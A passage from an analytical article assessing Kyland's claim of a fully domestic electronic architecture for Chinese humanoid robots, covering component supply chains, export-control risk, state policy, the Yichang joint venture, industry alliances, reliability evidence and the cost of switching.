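By this standard, Kyland's "fully domestic" claim is probably false, as it would be for almost any advanced computer. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes them mostly in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Kyland could have dropped the word "fully" and said that it controls the operating system and the bus and buys the chip from a Chinese designer. That claim would be easier to believe and still worth announcing.

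### Screws, gears and bearings

The four-part architecture excludes the parts that make up most of a humanoid's weight. *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, finds that 63% of the key companies in the global supply chain for humanoid components are Chinese. These firms make many types of actuators and supply the rare earths for strong motor magnets. The figure is a share of companies, so a small maker of ordinary parts counts as much as a firm that dominates its market.

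Precision screws show why that matters. A ball screw turns a motor's rotation into a straight push, with steel balls rolling between the threads to reduce friction. Its grooves must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, or the joint wears out and loses precision. According to MERICS, Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning.

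Some humanoids have screw-driven actuators that push and pull on the limbs like muscles, but others use motors that turn each joint through gears. Chinese factories also make planetary roller screws, a stronger type that uses threaded rollers instead of balls. The Yichang robot could therefore depend heavily on foreign screws or contain none.

Bearings are harder to avoid, since every rotating joint has them. Schaeffler and NSK are also among the world's largest bearing makers. Gears have become less of a problem because Leaderdrive, a Suzhou company, now competes with Japan's Harmonic Drive, which long led the market for the compact gears in robot joints. Chinese robot makers can buy cameras and laser scanners from suppliers that already serve the country's electric car industry.

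A Chinese ranking that MERICS cites grades motors, gears, screws and sensors together, giving Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. That is a strong position for China, but the combined grade doesn't show the country's gap in screws.

The domestic share of UBTECH's robots depends on whether it is measured by number of parts or by cost. 财联社 reports that over 90% of the core parts in UBTECH's full-size humanoids are domestic, including motor drives, sensors and controllers. But UBTECH's chairman, Zhou Jian, told 彭 and 郑 that the foreign chips robot makers use account for about a third of the cost of materials. If that holds for UBTECH's own robots, they are at most about two-thirds domestic by cost. Both figures can be right, since one chip can cost as much as dozens of brackets and bearings.

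LimX also needs computers outside the robot to train its models. According to 赵, it announced on 25 November that it would work with the AI company SenseTime on simulation and training. SenseTime has adapted its systems to nearly all the main Chinese AI chips, but it is unclear whether LimX's models will run on those chips.

### What could a foreign supplier switch off?

Foreign parts do not all carry the same risk. An Nvidia module is a physical product, so if the US government banned its sale, a robot maker would have to stop production once its stock ran out, and knowing how the module works would hardly help. According to figures 赵 cites from Dai Weimin, chairman of the chip company VeriSilicon, Nvidia has about 67% of the market for main robot chips and Chinese suppliers have about 5%. Dai sells chip-design services and benefits from alarm about that gap, but the figures fit what Chinese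 robot makers report about their own machines.

Depending on one supplier costs money even without a ban. In July, Nvidia raised the unit price of the Jetson T5000 from $2,999 to $4,999 on orders of 1,000. A company that planned to build 1,000 robots with it would have to pay $2 million more.

Linux and ROS are different because Chinese companies already have the code, and the licences let them use, copy and change it. No government can take those copies back, but one could make cooperation harder. In October 2024, the Linux project removed about a dozen developers with Russian ties from its list of maintainers because of sanctions. Russians could still download and modify Linux, but these developers lost their official role in deciding what went into it.

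If the same happened to China, Chinese programmers would have to maintain their own version of Linux. They could copy security fixes from the main version, but this would take more work as the two became more different. China could probably manage this. Huawei employs many experienced Linux programmers and started openEuler, a Chinese version of Linux. Speakers at the AGIROS conference described work to adapt openEuler's embedded edition to robots.

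Open standards carry even less risk. CAN is an ISO standard, and chip makers in many countries, including China, sell parts that follow it. EtherCAT belongs to the same series of international standards as AUTBUS. Beckhoff, the German company that invented EtherCAT, licenses it to chip makers. Beckhoff could in theory refuse new licences, but chips already in robots would keep working. HPMicro, a Shanghai company, makes microcontrollers with a licensed EtherCAT interface.

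Moving to AUTBUS could even make a robot maker more dependent on its supplier. A company that uses CAN can choose among dozens of chip suppliers, while one that uses AUTBUS probably has few choices besides Kyland. The Chinese state may reasonably prefer this dependence, since it has more influence over a company in Beijing than over one in Germany. The benefit to LimX is less obvious, since Kyland could raise its prices or drop the product. In August, 钛媒体 reported that Kyland and its partners had founded an alliance to connect the global supply chain through open standards. Robot makers will depend less on Kyland if other companies start making compatible AUTBUS chips.

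MaVIEW may do more to reduce foreign control than the bus does. Factories often program their machines with commercial tools from companies such as Siemens, and these suppliers can stop renewing licences or providing updates. But most humanoid developers use free tools, so MaVIEW's benefit is larger in factories than in robots.

By this reasoning, the Chinese AI chip would be the part of the architecture that contributes most to independence, and it is also the part Kyland has published the least about.

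### Does one robot support Li Qingdu's argument?

Li Qingdu thinks the robot matters less as a first than as a sign that China's robotics industry is moving from self-reliance in key components to control of the whole underlying system. "Localization here is not simply about replacing suppliers across the industrial chain," he told Global Times.

Li is probably right about the direction, though the Yichang robot is weak evidence for it. A country can make every motor and gear in a robot and still be unable to change how the robot works if foreign companies control the chips and software that coordinate the parts. Engineers who control the architecture can fix a security flaw without waiting for a supplier, connect a new kind of motor, or keep old robots running after a foreign company stops supporting them.

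The best evidence for Li's view is the number of separate efforts. AGIROS, OpenHarmony, D-Robotics and the UBTECH-MetaX joint venture all started before the Yichang launch and take different approaches. 证券时报 reports a marked increase in such work over the past year. Sun Bo, founder of the robot-computer maker MScape, also wants more of the robot's computing under domestic control, "from chips to the operating system", according to the article on CCPIT's site. Sun isn't asking for 100% localisation, so Li's thesis doesn't seem to depend on the "fully domestic" claim. A robot maker could control its architecture and still buy some foreign parts, as long as it could replace them.

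Progress is uneven, however. Xu Gongmei, co-founder of a company that supplies computing to robots over the network, told 彭 and 郑 that Chinese hardware now handles movement fairly well but runs planning models inefficiently. The founder of another robot company said that a Chinese chip had passed the company's initial tests but was not yet in large-scale use, and considered software Nvidia's main advantage. So China seems to have gained control of the "cerebellum", which handles movement, sooner than of the "brain", which handles planning and is where Nvidia is strongest.

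Li's two stages also overlap. The AI chip is both a component and part of the architecture. The industry has also started on the second stage without finishing the first, since China still largely imports precision screws, which are components.

A single robot can't show control in Li's sense, which depends on what happens over several years. LimX needed only a handful of chips to build it and could have taken them from existing stock, wherever they came from. Showing independence would require Chinese suppliers to keep producing the chips during an embargo and Chinese engineers to fix and update the software without outside help.

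Having many Chinese systems could also become a weakness. Wu Yanjun, who heads the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the AGIROS conference that the industry has scattered technical approaches, missing standards and high costs for adapting software to each robot. A developer who writes a program for Intewell may have to rewrite parts of it for OpenHarmony. Foreign makers that all use Linux and ROS mostly avoid this work, as do the many Chinese makers that still use them.

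## Who is backing the architecture, and will robot makers adopt it?

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for something like Kyland's architecture three years before the launch. Its 2023 guideline on humanoid robots, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*, asked for a dedicated operating system that is "highly real-time, highly reliable and highly intelligent", special chips for motion control and for decision-making, a networked control architecture, and toolkits for developers. Kyland's four parts match this list closely. Kyland may have had the guideline in mind when it drew up its own list, but 证券时报's company report dates the start of the work to 2016. The report also says that Intewell is part of a national project on robot operating systems.

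The ministry wanted China to mass-produce humanoids by 2025, have two or three companies with global influence, and ensure a "safe and effective supply" (安全有效供给) of core components. By 2027, it wants China to have a "secure and reliable industrial and supply chain system", in Xinhua's translation (*China aims to build innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025*, 2023).

China met the production goal. MERICS estimates that China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total. It is less clear whether it met the components goal, because MERICS finds that most major Chinese makers work with Nvidia's products in some way.

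The guideline doesn't require anyone to use Chinese parts. It doesn't contain the terms 国产 (domestic) or 自主可控 (independent and controllable), which recur in Kyland's statements. The ministry also encourages foreign companies to open research centres and factories in China. A robot maker could reasonably interpret "secure and reliable" as having two suppliers for every important part, at least one of them Chinese.

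The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, makes embodied AI a national priority and, according to MERICS, lists it as a top "new industry track". The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan name embodied AI as a future source of growth, alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and 6G. The recommendations set no quota for domestic parts in robots.

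The priority does bring money. According to MERICS, a national venture capital fund and three regional funds have 1 trillion yuan (about €120 billion) to invest over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. Some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of innovative automation projects, or offer discounts to buyers of humanoids. Hubei, where the launch took place, has had its own humanoid fund of 5 billion yuan ($690 million) since mid-2025 (TechNode, *China's Hubei province establishes $690 million fund to boost humanoid robot industry*, 2025). Its backers include several investment companies from Wuhan, the provincial capital. There is no sign that the fund has invested in Kyland's project in Yichang.

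In June 2026 the ministry and the commission that supervises China's central state-owned companies started a programme to train and use humanoids in real workplaces. According to Xinhua's *China's embodied AI enters critical phase for large-scale application* (2026), they want AI models and motion-control algorithms that adapt well to different uses. This latest programme therefore seems to focus more on what the robots can do than on which operating system or bus they use.

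### The Yichang venture

The robot probably made its debut in Yichang because Kyland has a business partner there. On 28 April 2026, Kyland announced a joint venture with Yichang Qichen Investment Development (宜昌启宸), Securities Times (证券时报) reported. By 11 May the two had registered it as the Hubei Intelligent Robot Industry Development Company, with capital of 350 million yuan (about $50 million).

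| Investor | Cash (million yuan) | Intellectual property (million yuan) | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyland and its subsidiaries | 50 | 200 | 71.43% |
| Yichang Qichen | 100 | 0 | 28.57% |

Qichen contributes two-thirds of the cash and gets less than a third of the company. Whether that is fair depends on the value of the intellectual property Kyland contributes. If the property is worth the full 200 million yuan, Qichen's share is worth the 100 million it paid. If the property is worth 100 million, the venture's total assets are 250 million and Qichen's share is worth about 71 million, falling to 43 million if the property is worth nothing. Chinese law requires an appraisal of such contributions, but appraisers have little evidence for valuing a technology with hardly any sales.

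The reports on the deal don't name Qichen's shareholders, so it is unclear whether public money is paying for the venture. The "Yichang" in its name is weak evidence of city ownership, because Chinese company names normally begin with a place. "Investment and development" is better evidence, because city governments often use companies with such names to attract industry. City ownership is the most likely explanation, but it is still a guess. China's public company register should list the shareholders.

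The venture plans to build a center for robot training and trials, an incubator for "OPCs" (usually short for one-person companies), and a testing and certification center. The certification center is separate from the state testing center whose staff tested the Yichang robot.

Kyland would have a conflict of interest in certifying robots because it owns most of the venture, part of LimX, and the architecture. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for certification bodies, requires them to be impartial and prohibits them from designing or making the products they certify. Chinese certifiers also need government approval. A certificate from Yichang would be much more credible if an outside body supervised the work and published its criteria.

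The center could still usefully test whether one company's AUTBUS motor drives work with another company's equipment, since the AUTBUS protocol standard contains no compliance tests. The EtherCAT Technology Group supports test centers that do this for EtherCAT. A similar service in Yichang would help Kyland attract other suppliers, and the center would not have to judge whether a whole robot is safe.

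### Three groups with similar names

Kyland helped start three industry groups between April and September 2026. The table gives the members that press reports name, besides Kyland.

| Month | Group | Named members |
|---|---|---|
| April | Consortium for a domestic robot electronic architecture (国产化机器人电子架构联合体) | Shenzhen Robotics Association, Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, UBTECH |
| August | International alliance for advanced intelligent robot electronic architecture (国际先进智能机器人电子架构联盟) | Moore Threads, AgiBot, UBTECH |
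| September | Alliance for a domestic electronic architecture for embodied AI robots (国产化具身智能机器人电子架构联盟) | Tsinghua University, AgiBot, LimX, Moore Threads |

The April and September entries come from 证券时报's company report, and the August one from 钛媒体. All three lists are incomplete. ChinaTechNews describes the September alliance as an expansion of the April consortium and omits the August one, while 证券时报 lists April and September as separate steps. The August and September alliances could be one organisation that changed its name, since AgiBot and Moore Threads appear in both. Kyland may also want an "international" alliance for foreign customers and a "domestic" one for Chinese officials.

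None of these reports mentions an order, a minimum purchase or a promise to use Kyland's parts, and the members' behaviour suggests that they have not committed to using only those parts. UBTECH is also designing its own robot chip with MetaX, the Beijing center chose the D-Robotics S600 for Tiangong 3.0, and AgiBot is working with more than one Chinese supplier of computing power.

Membership is attractive even to a company that never buys anything, because it probably costs little and gives early information about the technology, and it shows support for a government goal. Moore Threads has a different motive, because it sells chips that could go into the architecture. LimX is the only named member with a publicly known robot that uses the architecture, and Kyland is an investor in LimX. Unitree is not on any of the three lists.

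The working group on standards for industrial operating systems may matter more for sales. Kyland and 13 other organisations began setting it up in November. Kyland's statement in e-works lists the others, including the carmaker FAW, the oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec, and the electricity company Huadian. These four are large state-owned companies that could buy robots or tell suppliers what to put in them.

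No humanoid maker is on the list, though, and two of the founders, Huawei and ACOINFO (翼辉信息), compete with Kyland. Huawei has its own operating systems, and ACOINFO makes SylixOS, another Chinese real-time system. Neither is likely to accept a standard that only Kyland's Intewell can meet.

### How many robots use it?

Kyland told investors on 31 August that it was still delivering the architecture in small batches, as it had been when 第一财经 reported on the shipments in July. According to 证券时报, the company said that the number of customers, the number of sets and the value of sales were trade secrets. "Small batch" has no fixed meaning, so Kyland could have delivered 20 sets or 2,000.

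A supplier may have good reasons not to name its customers, who might not want competitors to know what they are testing. Publishing a total number of sets would reveal much less. MScape, the Shanghai maker of robot computers, has published its number of customers and the size of one large order, so not every supplier keeps such figures secret.

Kyland benefits from good news even without sales figures, because its shares can move sharply. On 5 June they rose 20%, the daily limit, and investors traded almost 1.5 billion yuan worth, more than four times the capital of the Yichang venture. The trading data don't show whether the rise had anything to do with robots.

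LimX and Kyland have not disclosed the financial terms of their arrangement, ChinaTechNews reports, so LimX may not have paid for the architecture in the Yichang robot. There have been no public reports of an order from LimX or any other robot maker since the launch. Kyland has to publish its annual report for 2026 by the end of April 2027. A separate figure for robot products would be much more useful for judging adoption than total revenue or profit, because Kyland also sells to factories, railways and other industries.

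The market Kyland wants to enter is growing quickly, but estimates of its size differ. According to a report released at the World Robot Conference in August and cited by Xinhua, China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total, which implies about 41,000 worldwide. IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide in the same period. The two probably define a humanoid differently, and one may include more small robots for education and entertainment. If Kyland had delivered 1,000 sets in that time, it would have supplied 2.5% of the conference report's Chinese total or 4% of IDC's world total.

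Many of these robots are poor candidates for Kyland's architecture. Bumi, from the Beijing company Noetix Robotics, is 98 centimetres tall, teaches children programming and dance, and has sold thousands of units online since April. Noetix announced it in 2025 at just under 10,000 yuan, a price that leaves little room for an industrial operating system and a new bus. Kyland's more likely customers are companies such as ROBOTERA, whose humanoids sort packages at more than ten Chinese logistics centers, where a sudden stop costs money.

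The Chinese Institute of Electronics expects China's humanoid market to reach about 870 billion yuan by 2030. At 160,000 yuan per robot, that would be 5.4 million robots. If China ships 80,000 in 2026, sales would have to almost triple every year for four years. This is slower than the growth from 2025 to 2026, but much harder to sustain from a larger base. The estimate may also include services and software, in which case fewer robots would be needed to reach it.

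### Reliability and running time

The doubts that 证券时报 reported from within the industry concern reliability, running time, developer support and cost.

The developers mainly cite the security test as evidence of reliability, but it did not measure how long the robot runs without a fault. Kyland can also cite Intewell's use in semiconductor plants, rail transport and aerospace. That experience is some evidence of reliability, because many operating system faults appear only after years of use. But equipment in a factory cabinet is not exposed to falls or to the repeated bending of network cables that walking causes.

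One demonstration robot can't supply the missing data. If the Yichang robot had worked eight hours a day from its launch to 5 December without a fault, it would have run for 544 hours. At the usual 95% confidence level, it could still average one fault about every 180 hours, or roughly every three weeks on that schedule. To show that faults are on average at least 10,000 hours apart, a fleet would need to run for about 30,000 combined hours without one.

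A hundred robots could do that in less than six weeks. If Kyland's July customers have put that many sets into daily use, the evidence may already exist. Kyland could publish the total hours and the number of faults without naming a customer, and that would do more to persuade other makers than forming another alliance.

### Developer support

LimX addresses the concern about developers with an open platform for training embodied AI models, which it says connects developers and business partners. Kyland introduced its own training platform, MaDo, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July. MaDo is meant for one-person robot companies and small firms, and covers general adaptation to an environment and training for a particular job.

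These platforms help people train AI models, but a maker that changes its operating system and bus has other problems. Suppose one ankle motor receives a late command once an hour. An engineer using Linux and EtherCAT can record the traffic with common tools and look for help in many places. With Intewell and AUTBUS, the engineer would probably have to call Kyland. That may be fine for a large customer with Kyland's staff on site, but a small firm might wait for days.

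Public manuals, sample code and an inexpensive development board would address the complaint more directly. So would a second supplier of AUTBUS chips.

### What would a switch cost?

Kyland has not published a price for the architecture, so the following numbers are only an illustration.

If a robot maker needs 20 engineers for a year to rewrite and retest its software, at 500,000 yuan each including overheads, the switch costs 10 million yuan. The number of robots it must sell to recover that money is 10 million yuan divided by the saving on each robot.

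| Source of the saving | Saving per robot (yuan) | Robots needed | Years at 530 robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper cables and bus chips | 500 | 20,000 | 38 |
| One computer fewer | 2,000 | 5,000 | 9 |
| AI chip at half the price of Nvidia's Jetson T5000 | 17,000 | 590 | 1.1 |

The 530 robots are roughly a year's sales for the average humanoid maker in China, at the conference report's rate of 40,000 robots in six months and MERICS's count of about 150 makers. But sales are uneven, with a few companies selling thousands and many selling almost none. The large companies could recover the cost faster, but they have the most existing code to rewrite and can negotiate better prices with their current suppliers.

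From the table, the AI chip looks like the best reason to switch. A Jetson T5000 costs about 34,000 yuan after Nvidia's price rise. MERICS cites a calculation that a humanoid becomes commercially viable at 160,000 yuan, when it would pay for itself in two years by replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. The module alone would be more than a fifth of that price. Chinese humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, so makers urgently need to cut costs.

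The price limit may be even lower, because UBTECH's founder has described humanoids in Chinese factories as only half as efficient as people. Unless it works longer hours, a robot that does half a worker's job saves 40,000 yuan a year, so it can cost at most 80,000 yuan to pay for itself in two years.

However, a maker can switch to a cheaper Chinese AI chip and keep Linux, ROS and its existing motor drives, though it would have to convert its AI models. Kyland therefore has to offer more than the saving on the chip, and the other two rows of the table show how hard that is to do through hardware costs alone. Subsidies could help a little. If a city paid 30% of the 10 million yuan, the maker that saves 2,000 yuan per robot would need to sell 3,500 robots to break even, instead of 5,000. At 530 a year, that would still take more than six years, a long time in an industry that MERICS describes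 as burning money in a price war.

### Would a US export ban change the calculation?

A robot maker might also switch to protect itself against new US export controls. Suppose it sells 5,000 robots a year, earns 50,000 yuan on each, and would lose half a year's sales if it could no longer buy Nvidia's modules. It would lose 125 million yuan. If the chance of this is 10% in any year, the expected loss is 12.5 million yuan a year, more than the total cost of switching in the example above.

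The maker could also stockpile half a year's supply, or 2,500 modules, for 85 million yuan. At 5% interest, tying up that money would cost about 4.3 million yuan a year, so stockpiling is cheaper than switching if the danger passes within about two years. But the stockpile would run out after six months, and the modules might be outdated before the maker needed them.

Here too, the risk comes mainly from the AI chip, so a worried maker might replace only that part.

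### Who is most likely to switch?

State-owned customers could influence robot makers' decisions about adopting the architecture more than the savings could. If an oil or electricity company required a domestic operating system and bus in its next tender for inspection robots, a maker would compare the 10 million yuan with the value of the whole contract. China's procurement rules don't yet require this, but the companies in the new standards group are large enough to set such conditions themselves.

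Kyland's architecture also suits these customers better than it suits homes or shopping malls. According to 证券时报's company report, it integrates industrial protocols and works closely with industrial AI agents. Engineers at a plant that already uses Kyland's networks and control software could presumably connect a humanoid to the production line with tools they know. A robot maker that wants to sell to such plants would gain customers by switching to the architecture, which is a stronger reason to switch than a lighter cable.

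Exporters have less reason to change. A foreign factory gains nothing from a robot being fully Chinese, and some buyers would consider it a drawback. A maker that sold robots with Kyland's architecture at home and with Linux and EtherCAT abroad would have to test every software update twice.

Over the next year or two, robot makers will most likely adopt only parts of the architecture. Some will probably keep their existing bus but use Intewell in robots for state-owned factories, or replace an Nvidia module with a Chinese chip. The converters between AUTBUS and older networks make this gradual change easier. A large maker such as Unitree seems unlikely to adopt all four parts without a US ban or a firm order from a Chinese customer.

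Robot makers also have more pressing engineering work. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told Xinhua that the industry will reach its tipping point when a robot can do about 80% of tasks in almost any unfamiliar place. A faster bus and a better-isolated operating system may make such a robot more dependable, but most of the ability that robots still lack has to come from their AI models.
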